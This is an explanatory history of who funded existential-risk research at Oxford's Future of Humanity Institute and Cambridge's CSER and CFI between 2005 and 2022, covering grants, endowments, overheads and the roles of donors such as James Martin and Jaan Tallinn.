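# Who paid for existential-risk research at Oxford and Cambridge, 2005 to 2022

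## What were these institutes, and how does a donor pay for research inside a university?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Between 2005 and 2022, three institutes did much of the research on such risks at Oxford and Cambridge: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge led with Oxford as a partner. Their subjects included pandemics, environmental collapse and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A few private donors and charitable foundations paid for most of the work.

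The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. It belonged to both Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary school that began with a gift from the technology writer James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) is a history by a former researcher there, who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He recalls three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years, and about 40 staff at the peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. The institute's first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs and other technologies to raise human abilities. By about 2010 the institute was turning towards global catastrophes and AI, and Bostrom's book on AI, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014. The Governance of AI Program, a group on AI policy, followed in 2017.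 Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

CSER was founded in 2012 by Huw Price, a Cambridge professor of philosophy, Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 post by the centre's acting manager. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) then agreed to host it. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and the full-time team later numbered fourteen, according to CSER's *About us*. They study biological and environmental risks, risks from AI, and how to manage extreme technological risk in general.

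Staff at CSER and CRASSH developed the proposal for CFI, but CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes it as a stand-alone centre. It began in 2016 on a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that funds academic research. Price became director, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy, and the centre had smaller branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, expected about ten new postdoctoral posts across these sites. He described the centre's remit as broader than CSER's interest in catastrophic AI risk, including autonomous weapons, the different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology.

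Academic funders prefer prestigious fields with a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. As Sandberg points out, FHI started with none of these. Research on human extinction drew on philosophy, computer science, biology and economics, so reviewers in any one discipline had little reason to treat it as their own.

### From a gift to a researcher's salary

None of the three institutes was a legal entity separate from its university, so a donor to CSER was legally a donor to Cambridge. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, the record of a grant for CSER's work, lists the recipient as "The Chancellor, Masters and Scholars of the University of Cambridge", the university's corporate name.

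The donor and the academics first agree on what the money is for, how much the donor will give, how long it should last and what the academics will report back. A university's fundraising staff may bring the two sides together. Bostrom took his case to Oxford's development office after he learned that Martin planned to fund research on the future, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

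The university then has to accept the money. If a funder limits the number of bids, the university also has to choose among its own academics before bidding. The Leverhulme Trust let each university lead only one bid for a research centre in its 2018 round. Oxford Faculty of Law's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* gave 20 October 2017 as the date for Oxford's internal selection, more than eleven weeks before the Trust's deadline.

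The host faculty, the department that employs the institute's staff, then opens an account for the grant and approves the posts. FHI's administrators had a joke unit of effort for this stage, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Sandberg says this was the actual effort needed to get one small grant into FHI's account at the Faculty of Philosophy after both the funder and the university had approved it. His story is a complaint about a single grant, but it shows that the faculty's approval was a separate hurdle.

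FHI's appointment panels included faculty members from outside the institute, and Sandberg thinks this pushed early hiring towards people whose work other academics would recognise. Contracts were for a fixed term of two or three years, and he estimates that the institute offered an extension to about 30% of its hires. He says the institute chose short contracts deliberately, because dismissing anyone at Oxford was close to impossible and a short contract let it take a chance on an unusual candidate. Short grants were another reason for short contracts, since a faculty that signed a permanent contract against a three-year grant would have to find the salary itself in the fourth year.

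Turning a grant into a working institute takes time. The Leverhulme Trust's grant for CFI became public in December 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the executive director to start in October 2016 and the researchers in April 2017, sixteen months after the announcement.

### Kinds of money

An endowment is money that the university invests so that the returns pay for something indefinitely. A grant is money that the institute spends until it runs out. At a return of 4% a year, a £1m endowment yields £40,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one researcher. The same £1m as a five-year grant provides £200,000 a year, enough for a small team, but nothing after the fifth year. James Martin's money reached FHI as a multi-year grant with extensions.

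Donors also differ in how much they restrict the use of their money. Restricted funding is for a named project or post. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* is an example from Cambridge, with a named director, a described programme of work, and start and end dates. A later grant to FHI was for doctoral places only, according to the funder's text copied in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. An institute may spend unrestricted funding as it judges best, or add it to its reserves, the unspent money that covers gaps between grants.

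The use of reserves is clearest in hiring. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, sets out its reasoning in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). With reserves, an institute can make a firm job offer while a grant application is pending, and can promise to keep a researcher on between grants.

Funders also differ in which costs they will cover. University research uses buildings, libraries, finance offices and personnel departments, and universities call these shared costs overheads. The University of Leeds' *Costing and Pricing* describes full economic costing, the standard method British universities use to calculate a project's total cost, including overheads. Research councils, the public bodies that distribute government money for research, pay 80% of that total, according to the Healthcare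 Infection Society's *Costings summary*. The society, a medical charity, leaves overheads to the host institution.

Suppose that a project has a full economic cost of £1m. Of this, £600,000 goes on direct costs such as fixed-term salaries, equipment and travel, and £400,000 is the share of permanent academics' time, buildings and administration. A research council pays £800,000, and the university finds the other £200,000. A charity that covers direct costs alone pays £600,000, and the university finds £400,000. Queen Mary University of London's *Research Grants and Contracts Overhead Policy* has a formula for the difference:

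overhead rate = (grant income − direct costs) ÷ direct costs

For the research council the rate is (800,000 − 600,000) ÷ 600,000, or about 33%. For the charity it is zero.

The Leverhulme Trust is a charity of this second kind. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, its terms for the 2018 round excluded overheads and full economic costing and required the host to supply office and work space. At least 75% of the money had to be spent on research staff. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing*, which assumed that a coming round would follow the pattern of earlier ones, warned that centre directors would also need significant extra time, at the university's expense, for the full ten years. A large gift can therefore leave its host worse off in cash, which gives a faculty reason to scrutinise a grant that a donor and an institute have already agreed.

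These institutes sometimes received public money. The European Union paid for FHI's project on human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, and the European Research Council later awarded FHI €2m for work on decisions under uncertainty. In January 2013, CSER applied to the same council for money to run a five-year research programme, under the title "A New Science of Existential Risk". The application passed the first two rounds, and CSER reported that the reviewers ranked it highly, but it failed in the last round.

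### Giving through another charity

Some donors fund university research through a second charity, which chooses the projects and passes the money on. In January 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Elon Musk announced a $10m gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, and FLI then invited research proposals on making AI systems robust and beneficial.

Such a donor probably values an intermediary mainly for its labour and judgement. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that FLI selected 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, and University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) mentions a thorough academic review. A single rich person has neither the staff nor the expertise to run a competition of that size. An intermediary also lets several donors share one selection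 process. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to FLI's competition and did not have to run its own.

Tallinn came to use a similar arrangement through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants made largely with his money. In *Fundraising Success*, CSER thanks SFF and the Isaac Newton Trust, whose five-year grant came with matching gifts from other donors. The EA Forum's reference pages *Future of Humanity Institute* and *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* give SFF's totals for the two older institutes.

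### The main awards, 2005 to 2022

Amounts are in the currency of the source. A dash marks a missing figure or term.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | FHI | £1.3m | 2006–2012, with extensions | Sandberg |
| 2011 | Oxford Martin School, technology programme | FHI | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Sandberg |
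| 2013 | Jaan Tallinn | CSER | — | Seed gift | *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* |
| 2013 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | FHI | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Sandberg |
| July 2015 | FLI | FHI, jointly with CSER | $1.5m | Up to 3 years | Future of Life Institute |
| October 2015 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | CSER | $2,744,668 | 3 years | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
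| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | CFI | £10m | 10 years | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | FHI | £760,000 in total | — | Sandberg |
| By March 2017 | European Research Council | FHI | €2m | — | Sandberg |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1,620,452 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3m | — | Sandberg |
| After July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI, doctoral places | $939,263 | — | Longterm Wiki |
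| 2019 | Isaac Newton Trust | CSER | — | 5 years | CSER |
| December 2019 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | CSER | — | 3 years | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| To June 2022 | SFF | CSER | Over $200,000 in total | — | EA Forum |
| To July 2022 | SFF | FHI | Nearly $250,000 in total | — | EA Forum |

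## How did James Martin's gift pay for the Future of Humanity Institute?

James Martin (1933–2013) was a British consultant on information technology who became one of Oxford's largest donors. The son of a clerical worker, he studied physics at Oxford on a scholarship before joining IBM. The Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* (2013) traces his fortune to 1977, when he took a sabbatical from IBM to lecture business executives on the coming computer revolution and made his first million dollars. His book *The Wired Society*, published the next year, described a world networked by personal computers, with telecommuting and electronic commerce. He wrote over 100 textbooks, according to Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, and founded an international consulting firm.

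Martin said his interest in human survival grew out of a lecture he gave in Hong Kong on 12 September 2001. He had revised his speech to address the previous day's attacks on the United States, but the first question from the audience was about an IBM operating system. He decided that he had been spending his time on minor details of technology. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) reported that he also thought universities were badly organised for large questions because their researchers had become too specialised.

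Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and he had met Martin in the early 2000s. He learned of Martin's plans for Oxford through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, which led him to approach the development office. FHI's staff told a more colourful story, in which Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors. Asterisk describes the dinner as institute lore, with details that are hazy after twenty years. The two men stayed in contact. Martin made a documentary in 2006 that featured Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that Martin argued FHI's case on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research.

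### How much Martin gave, and when

Martin's first large promise to Oxford was to fund a single institute. *Student largesse* (Times Higher Education, March 2004) reported that he would give £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, and that the sum could pass £1m a year within two decades.

The gift that created the School followed in June 2005. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* put it at £60m, and Guinnessy gave the same figure and its dollar equivalent, $100m. Later writers give other amounts in pounds, mostly because they converted the $100m at the exchange rate when they wrote. In March 2009 the environmental news site edie gave £71m, and a year later Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* gave £66m. Asterisk's figure of over £70m probably comes from a conversion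 made in about 2009. The Independent's *Computer tycoon's $50m bequest secures Oxford research into sciences* gave £100m, which looks like a dollar figure with the wrong currency sign.

Martin made a second pledge in March 2009, during the financial crisis. He offered up to $50m if other donors gave the School the same amount within a year, in gifts of at least $1m each. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, counted 30 donors who met the terms, among them the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft. Martin's two gifts total $150m, the same figure as in the Los Angeles Times obituary.

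The matched money paid for 19 projects on subjects such as vaccine design, tidal power and the future of cities. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) lists FHI as an existing institute of the School under ethics and governance, beside a new programme on mind and machine.

### A permanent School and a three-year institute

The 2005 gift was an endowment. Oxford invested the £60m to give the School about £3m a year for research in perpetuity, a return of 5%. The School controlled that income, and its institutes had to win their share.

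*New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, describes the School as a hub with changeable spokes. The hub was a director, a small administrative staff and about ten fellows. The spokes were research institutes, at first including the Institute for the Future of the Mind, under Susan Greenfield, and the Oxford Institute of Ageing, under Sarah Harper. Nearly all received only three years' funding, in return for a project outline with clearly defined objectives. The exception was the Institute for Science and Civilisation, which Martin had promised in 2004 to support and which was meant to bring together the other institutes' work.

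FHI was one of the programmes the School funded. Its grant paid for a few people for three years, and the School then extended it until 2012. This arrangement suited the School, which could move its income to new subjects as old projects ended. The School had supported more than 100 programmes by its twentieth anniversary, according to Oxford Martin School's *20 Years of Impact* (2025). But the arrangement left FHI with no capital, so it had to make a case for more funding each time its money ran low.

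Endowing FHI at the level of its first School grant would have taken roughly a sixteenth of what Martin gave in 2005. With its extensions, that grant came to £1.3m over seven years, or about £186,000 a year. At the School's own 5% return, an endowment of about £3.7m would have produced that income indefinitely. It would not have let FHI grow, and inflation would have reduced the value of a fixed income, but it would have covered salaries for a core staff.

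### FHI's income to 2016

Sandberg lists the institute's early funding in a footnote to his history. Besides the £1.3m, he records £1.2m from a second School award for a programme on future technology, £225,000 from a private donor to supplement that award, £0.9m from the reinsurer Amlin, and £760,000 from a few individuals.

These sums total about £4.4m, or £4.2m if Sandberg counted the £225,000 among the individual gifts. They exclude the European Union's payment for the enhancement project, for which he gives no figure, and the grants that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. He estimates that the School supplied 60% of FHI's income between 2005 and 2016, but the true share was lower because his estimate excludes the same money.

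The table below spreads each award evenly over the calendar years that Sandberg gives for it. It omits the individual gifts because they are undated. Actual spending must have been less regular, and the 2015 grants partly offset the drop in the last row.

| Years | Awards running | Average a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | First School grant | £186,000 |
| 2012 | First School grant, technology programme, private supplement | £661,000 |
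| 2013–2014 | Technology programme, private supplement, Amlin | £700,000 |
| 2015–2016 | Amlin | £225,000 |

For its first six years, FHI had a School grant of about £186,000 a year to support a director and three researchers. That is about £46,000 per person, which would also have had to cover employment costs, travel and any conferences. The School's support grew sharply only after 2011, and the new money was due to end after three years.

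### Work that had to be delivered

Three researchers could not cover everything the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had set out to do. Its original web page, from before it had advertised any posts, listed four research programmes: global catastrophic risks, the use of science and medicine to raise human potential, the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the effects of future technologies such as molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence. FHI needed other funders to keep even a small staff on these subjects, and those funders wanted particular pieces of work.

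The first of these was ENHANCE, the EU-funded project on human enhancement. Several groups divided the subject, and the Oxford group took cognitive enhancement, meaning ways to improve memory, attention and other mental abilities. FHI did this work with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was founded at Oxford in 2003 and shared offices with FHI. Under an EU grant of this kind, researchers must produce an agreed list of outputs for the funder, known as deliverables. Sandberg says the staff tried to produce these while keeping time for the questions that interested them more.

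Through ENHANCE, the EU funded research that FHI already wanted to do. Two of FHI's four opening programmes were about improving human beings, and Bostrom and Savulescu had worked on the subject before the institute existed. But the project probably took up too large a share of FHI's effort, since it had fixed products to deliver and occupied much of a very small staff. By about 2010 the institute had concluded that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than global catastrophes and AI, and it let most of that work wind down.

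Amlin's project was further from the institute's interests. Insurers use models to estimate their losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other catastrophes, and many rely on the same few models. If one of those models is wrong, companies that look independent will misprice the same risk in the same direction, and a single disaster could damage them all. Amlin asked whether this could produce a systemic crisis like the banking crisis of 2007–2008. FHI's researchers studied the models, the biases of the people who used them and how beliefs about risk spread through the industry. In 2015 the collaboration produced a scoring system for systemic risk.

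Sandberg believes the Amlin collaboration was the first with industry in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. He calls the research useful and indirectly linked to FHI's concerns, but "not a natural fit". FHI later handed it over to a further collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. Amlin's £0.9m was nevertheless the largest sum FHI received from any outside source in these accounts. An institute with a secure income could have declined the money or accepted a smaller project.

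### Chasing academic money

The shortage of money also affected what FHI's staff wrote. Sandberg remembers strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise as scholarly, and says that staff sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The output was very large for a group of this size. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, with another 32 papers in preparation. Sandberg is proud of this record, which includes work that is still cited, but he concedes that a fair amount of it may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance the institute's aims.

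He supports the point with a comment from LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality that grew out of a blog FHI had helped to start in 2006. The commenter was answering a complaint that the institute's work lacked focus, and blamed a lack of unrestricted funds and guaranteed future funding. The commenter said that because private donors gave too little, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced the institute into work less relevant to the important problems. The commenter feared a vicious circle in which private donors would see this work and take it as a reason not to give.

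Sandberg does not name the commenter, who writes as a member of the institute. The comment is also an appeal for money, made in a discussion about what an extra dollar achieves. The commenter had an interest in persuading readers that a gift to FHI would go to better work than the published record suggested. Sandberg's recollections, written after the institute had closed and no longer needed to raise money, support the substance of the complaint.

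The case against academic funders in particular is weaker. ENHANCE was public research money for a subject on FHI's own list, and Amlin, a private company, funded the project that Sandberg singles out as a poor fit. Restricted money was difficult for FHI whoever gave it, because making the products a funder had named left a staff of three little time for other work. Private gifts were useful to FHI when they came without such terms.

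### What the School wanted in return

The School's own money was also restricted, since it went to an institute with an agreed outline, but that outline was broad. The School's other institutes studied specific subjects such as migration, ageing or infectious disease, while FHI's role was to look for long-term issues that cut across them. Few departments or research councils would have paid for this in 2005. Sandberg credits Martin's belief that the twenty-first century would "make or break" humanity, which gave an institute on human extinction an obvious place in the School.

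The second award was just as broad, with a stated mission to analyse long-range technological change and the social effects of technologies that might transform society. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the researchers looked thirty to fifty years ahead and studied machine superintelligence in detail, alongside broader work on human enhancement, synthetic biology and surveillance. The programme's publications include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and papers on patent backlogs and the economies of American cities. The programme also produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg describes as widely cited and widely misunderstood.

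In exchange, the School wanted research that could be useful outside the university. Under its director, Ian Goldin, each group had to do excellent work and also be able to answer what Sandberg calls the "so what?" question, by explaining how its research could change the world. The School would then help to pay for policy outreach. The School says its general criteria require research to be of the highest academic calibre, to address issues of global significance, and to be work that could not have gone ahead without its support. The magazine ASEE Prism reported that the School was interested only in research that would make a "tangible difference" to humanity's worst problems or to the development of better technologies.

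Sandberg does not remember this as an awkward test for FHI, even though the institute was concerned with events that might lie decades away. He says the School's readiness to support policy work helped sustain FHI's ambition, and his complaints about the early years concern the shortage of money and the academic expectations surrounding the institute. He benefited from the School and looks back with some affection, but he freely criticises Oxford elsewhere in the same history, so the lack of complaint here is some evidence that the test was not awkward.

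### The end of School funding

The School supported FHI from 2005 until 2015, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). In Sandberg's accounts, the last School money is in 2014. The difference probably comes from the technology programme, which the School dates from 2011 to 2015. FHI secured the award in 2011, received money for 2012–2014, and seems to have closed the programme in 2015.

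Neither Sandberg nor the School gives a reason for the ending, and there is no sign of a quarrel. In July 2015, the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* still described Bostrom as one of the School's longest-standing experts. Three years later, the School's new director, Charles Godfray, welcomed Open Philanthropy's donation of up to £13.3m to FHI, and many FHI researchers were still working with the School's programmes.

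The grant most likely ended because its term was up. The School funded its institutes for fixed periods, and FHI had by then drawn on the money for about ten years, far longer than the original three. The rule about funding work that could not happen otherwise also counted against another extension, because by the middle of 2015 other donors were willing to pay for research on AI risk. Martin had died in June 2013, with about eighteen months of the School's money still to come. His endowment did not depend on him, but FHI had lost the person who spoke for it on his visits to Oxford.

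The technology programme's research on automation and jobs stayed with the School, under an Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment that later became the Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work. FHI had to look elsewhere for its next core funding.

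## What did Jaan Tallinn's money do for the Cambridge centre?

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who trained in physics and made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, the internet calling service. He sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005, and later invested in other European technology companies. By one estimate, he was worth $900m in 2019 (Fortune, 2020).

In 2007 Tallinn came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that an AI more intelligent than people would end human civilisation. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's articles and spent most of a year reading them. The two men then met in California and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote a $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where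 Yudkowsky worked. Fortune instead traces his concern to his early investment in the London AI company DeepMind. The essays probably came first, because DeepMind did not exist until 2010.

Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Huw Price and Martin Rees in 2012. Tallinn had money to start the centre, and Price and Rees had the standing to set it up at Cambridge. Price had met Tallinn in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen. According to Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer.

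### The seed gift

The University of Cambridge has not published the size of Tallinn's gift. Its *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* calls it "a generous donation" and gives no terms. A Popular Science profile written six years later puts his initial outlay at close to $200,000, but does not say whether he paid it all at once or how long he meant it to last.

Tallinn's $200,000 was worth about £125,000 at the 2012 exchange rate. The Oxford Martin School gave FHI more than that per year, on average, in FHI's early years. Tallinn's gift could pay for someone to organise a centre, but not for a research team.

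By 2018 Tallinn was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one would work. He had given more than $600,000 to Yudkowsky's institute and more than $310,000 to FHI, which he called "the most interesting place in the universe". The figure for CSER covers only his first outlay, so it is not strictly comparable with these totals, but there is little sign that CSER, which he helped to found, was his main interest as a donor.

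### Three years without researchers

CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. Before then, the centre had to recruit advisers, hold events and apply for grants, and in 2013 two more donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, helped to pay for this work. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Elenowitz was managing director of a New York fund that invests in start-ups and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office.

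According to CSER, the donors' gifts would cover a year of workshops, lectures, grant-writing, fundraising, press work, and building a network of researchers. CSER did not publish the amounts. None of this was research, but a large grant application takes months to prepare, and the grant cannot fund that work.

CSER announced the two gifts along with the failure of its bid to the European Research Council. Without that grant, the centre had no money for researchers' salaries and spent about two more years looking for other grants. Tallinn, Wage and Elenowitz kept the centre going in the meantime, which was probably the most important thing Tallinn's money did for it.

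### The Templeton grants

The money for salaries came from Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the investor John Templeton had set up. It awarded Cambridge $2,744,668 for a project called "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", to run from October 2015 to September 2018 with Price as director. The grant averaged about $915,000 a year, and its total was almost 14 times Tallinn's reported outlay. The first researchers arrived a month before the grant formally began, which suggests that CSER hired them relying on the grant.

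The grant was restricted, but it left researchers a wide choice of subjects, which suited a new centre. They were to draw up a preliminary model of what studying and managing extreme risks from technology would require, put parts of it into practice, and revise it based on what succeeded or failed. The foundation also wanted the centre to enlarge the community of academics, technologists and policymakers who knew about these risks.

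Templeton World Charity Foundation made a second award, of $1,606,435, for December 2019 to November 2022. Rees directed the project, which the foundation describes as building on the success of a pilot. The researchers were to model how global risks interact, write policy proposals with the people who might use them, and build an audience for the work. The award averaged about $535,000 a year, some 40% less than the first.

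There was also a 14-month gap between the two grants. Unless Cambridge had money left over from the first, CSER had to pay its researchers from other sources during that time. The Isaac Newton Trust's grant, which began in 2019, would have helped with part of this.

The two Templeton grants came to $4.35m in total. Tallinn's gift had helped create a centre that could apply for money on this scale, but the Templeton grants paid for most of the early research.

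After the second grant ended, CSER again relied on a few large gifts. One was $1m from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn had also co-founded. According to FLI's *University of Cambridge* (2023), its support allowed CSER to fund a director's post for five years, and the centre could not have recruited its new director without it. Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur and friend of Rees, later gave several million dollars to endow a professorship at the centre, which was by then more than ten years old. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees calls the gift a step towards making CSER a permanent part of the university.

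### Later support from Tallinn

Tallinn's later gifts to CSER went mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund began in 2019 with about $2m from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that supports university research groups. According to SFF, BERI's money had come from Tallinn's donations.

SFF leaves much of the choice of grants to advisers called recommenders. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. Suppose a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for a research centre would do more good than any other grant, but the next $100,000 would do more good at a laboratory. The centre gets $100,000, and then the laboratory takes priority. The donors make similar estimates of how far to defer to each recommender, and a computer program combines the estimates.

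In the first half of 2021 the process had six recommenders and two donors, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. The donors could adjust the final amounts and also give outside the process. Tallinn had therefore delegated much of the work of choosing between applicants, but he still made the decision himself.

The amounts below, for Tallinn's support of research groups at Oxford and Cambridge, come from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

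| Group | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger's research group, Cambridge | $1,000,000 | Cambridge in America |
| BERI's collaboration with FHI | $478,000 | BERI |
| CSER | $145,000 | Cambridge in America |
| BERI's collaboration with CSER | $37,000 | BERI |

Cambridge in America is the university's fundraising charity in the United States. BERI, by contrast, held the $37,000 and could spend it for CSER's benefit without passing it through a university account. Both of CSER's awards were unrestricted.

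These are recommendations, and SFF warned that some of the grants might fall through if they were too hard to arrange. CSER has publicly thanked SFF for its support, so at least some of the money reached the centre.

According to published totals, SFF had granted over $200,000 to CSER and nearly $250,000 to FHI by mid-2022. The FHI total must exclude money paid to BERI, because BERI's collaboration with FHI was due $478,000 in this round alone. If the CSER total also excludes money paid to BERI, it includes the $145,000 but not the $37,000, and CSER received at least another $55,000 in other rounds.

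CSER, which Tallinn had founded, and its collaboration with BERI together accounted for about 2% of the $9.5m in grants that SFF listed for him in that round. Krueger's group at Cambridge, which does technical research on AI safety and is not part of CSER, was to receive more than five times as much from him.

Tallinn's money may also have supported CSER indirectly, through a much smaller grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) records $6,917 for a research assistant to work with CSER researchers Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin. SFF listed $675,000 from Tallinn for the fund in the same half-year, but other donors also gave to it, and nothing links his money to this grant.

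In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn also publicly committed to how much he would give between 2020 and 2024. The pledge covered his giving as a whole, so CSER still had to compete for a share of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to CSER in its main rounds for 2024, 2025 or 2026, although in 2024 Tallinn gave $280,000 to another Cambridge programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility.

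### Founder, donor and investor

Tallinn has also invested in companies that build advanced AI. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board as an investor director, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before CSER had hired any researchers. In 2021 Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, both invested in the first funding round of Anthropic, another AI company.

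Tallinn's shares in AI companies gave him a conflict of interest. If CSER researchers argued for strict limits on AI development, and governments agreed, those shares could lose much of their value. His wealth also pays for his philanthropy, so the organisations he supports stand to gain when AI companies do well.

On the podcast Manifold, Tallinn said that he invests in AI companies to have a voice in them and to take the place of investors who do not care about the dangers. He said he is always a small investor because he tries not to speed the companies up. Elsewhere he has argued that well-known AI founders could easily raise the money from other people, and that he can give more to safety work when his investments pay off. He concedes that an investment can signal approval of a company, and says this made him hesitate over Anthropic.

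The argument about having a voice is the weakest part of this defence. When the podcast's host asked whether he tells Anthropic's chief executive to stop, Tallinn said he does not try, because it would not work. His public statements do count in his favour. In the same interview he called the most advanced AI experiments "completely reckless", which an investor trying to protect the value of his shares would not say.

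There is some evidence that Tallinn stayed out of CSER's management. CSER's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a co-founder and a member of the advisory board, while Price and Rees directed the Templeton projects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's former executive director, recalls that the founder whose views were closest to his own took a hands-off role, for what he considers sound reasons. He does not name this founder, but Tallinn is the most likely of the three, since the other two ran the centre's largest grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh also remembers a board of senior professors, most of them from outside the field, whose views differed from his.

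Tallinn did think AI mattered most. By 2018 CSER had about 20 researchers, who studied climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons as well as AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs", which might lead people to worry about AI. The centre's range of subjects therefore suited his purposes, so it is poor evidence that he stayed out of decisions about its research. He was also in touch with the staff, and had dinner with Ó hÉigeartaigh during the same visit to Cambridge.

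Known funding from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) up to 2022 comes to roughly $440,000, about a tenth of what the Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded. Tallinn may have made other gifts that were not made public, but these figures suggest that CSER could have kept most of its researchers without his support.

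## What did the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants buy?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the US non-profit Jaan Tallinn co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists a document on research priorities and a $10m gift from Elon Musk among the results. FLI also published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. DeepMind's founders and senior AI researchers from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and Musk cited their agreement as his reason for donating.

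### How the competition worked

FLI offered about $6m of Musk's money in the first round. Researchers at universities and other non-profits could apply for funding for up to three years from September 2015, according to the call for proposals reprinted in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. A small team could ask for a project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. A larger group could ask for $500,000 to $2m to set up a research centre, but only on AI policy, including forecasts of how AI would develop. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education.

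FLI wanted proposals that ordinary funders would probably reject as too long-term, too speculative or too far from the mainstream. Applicants had to aim to make AI safer or more beneficial rather than more capable, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more powerful. These terms suited the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had spent its early years fitting its interests to academic funders' requirements.

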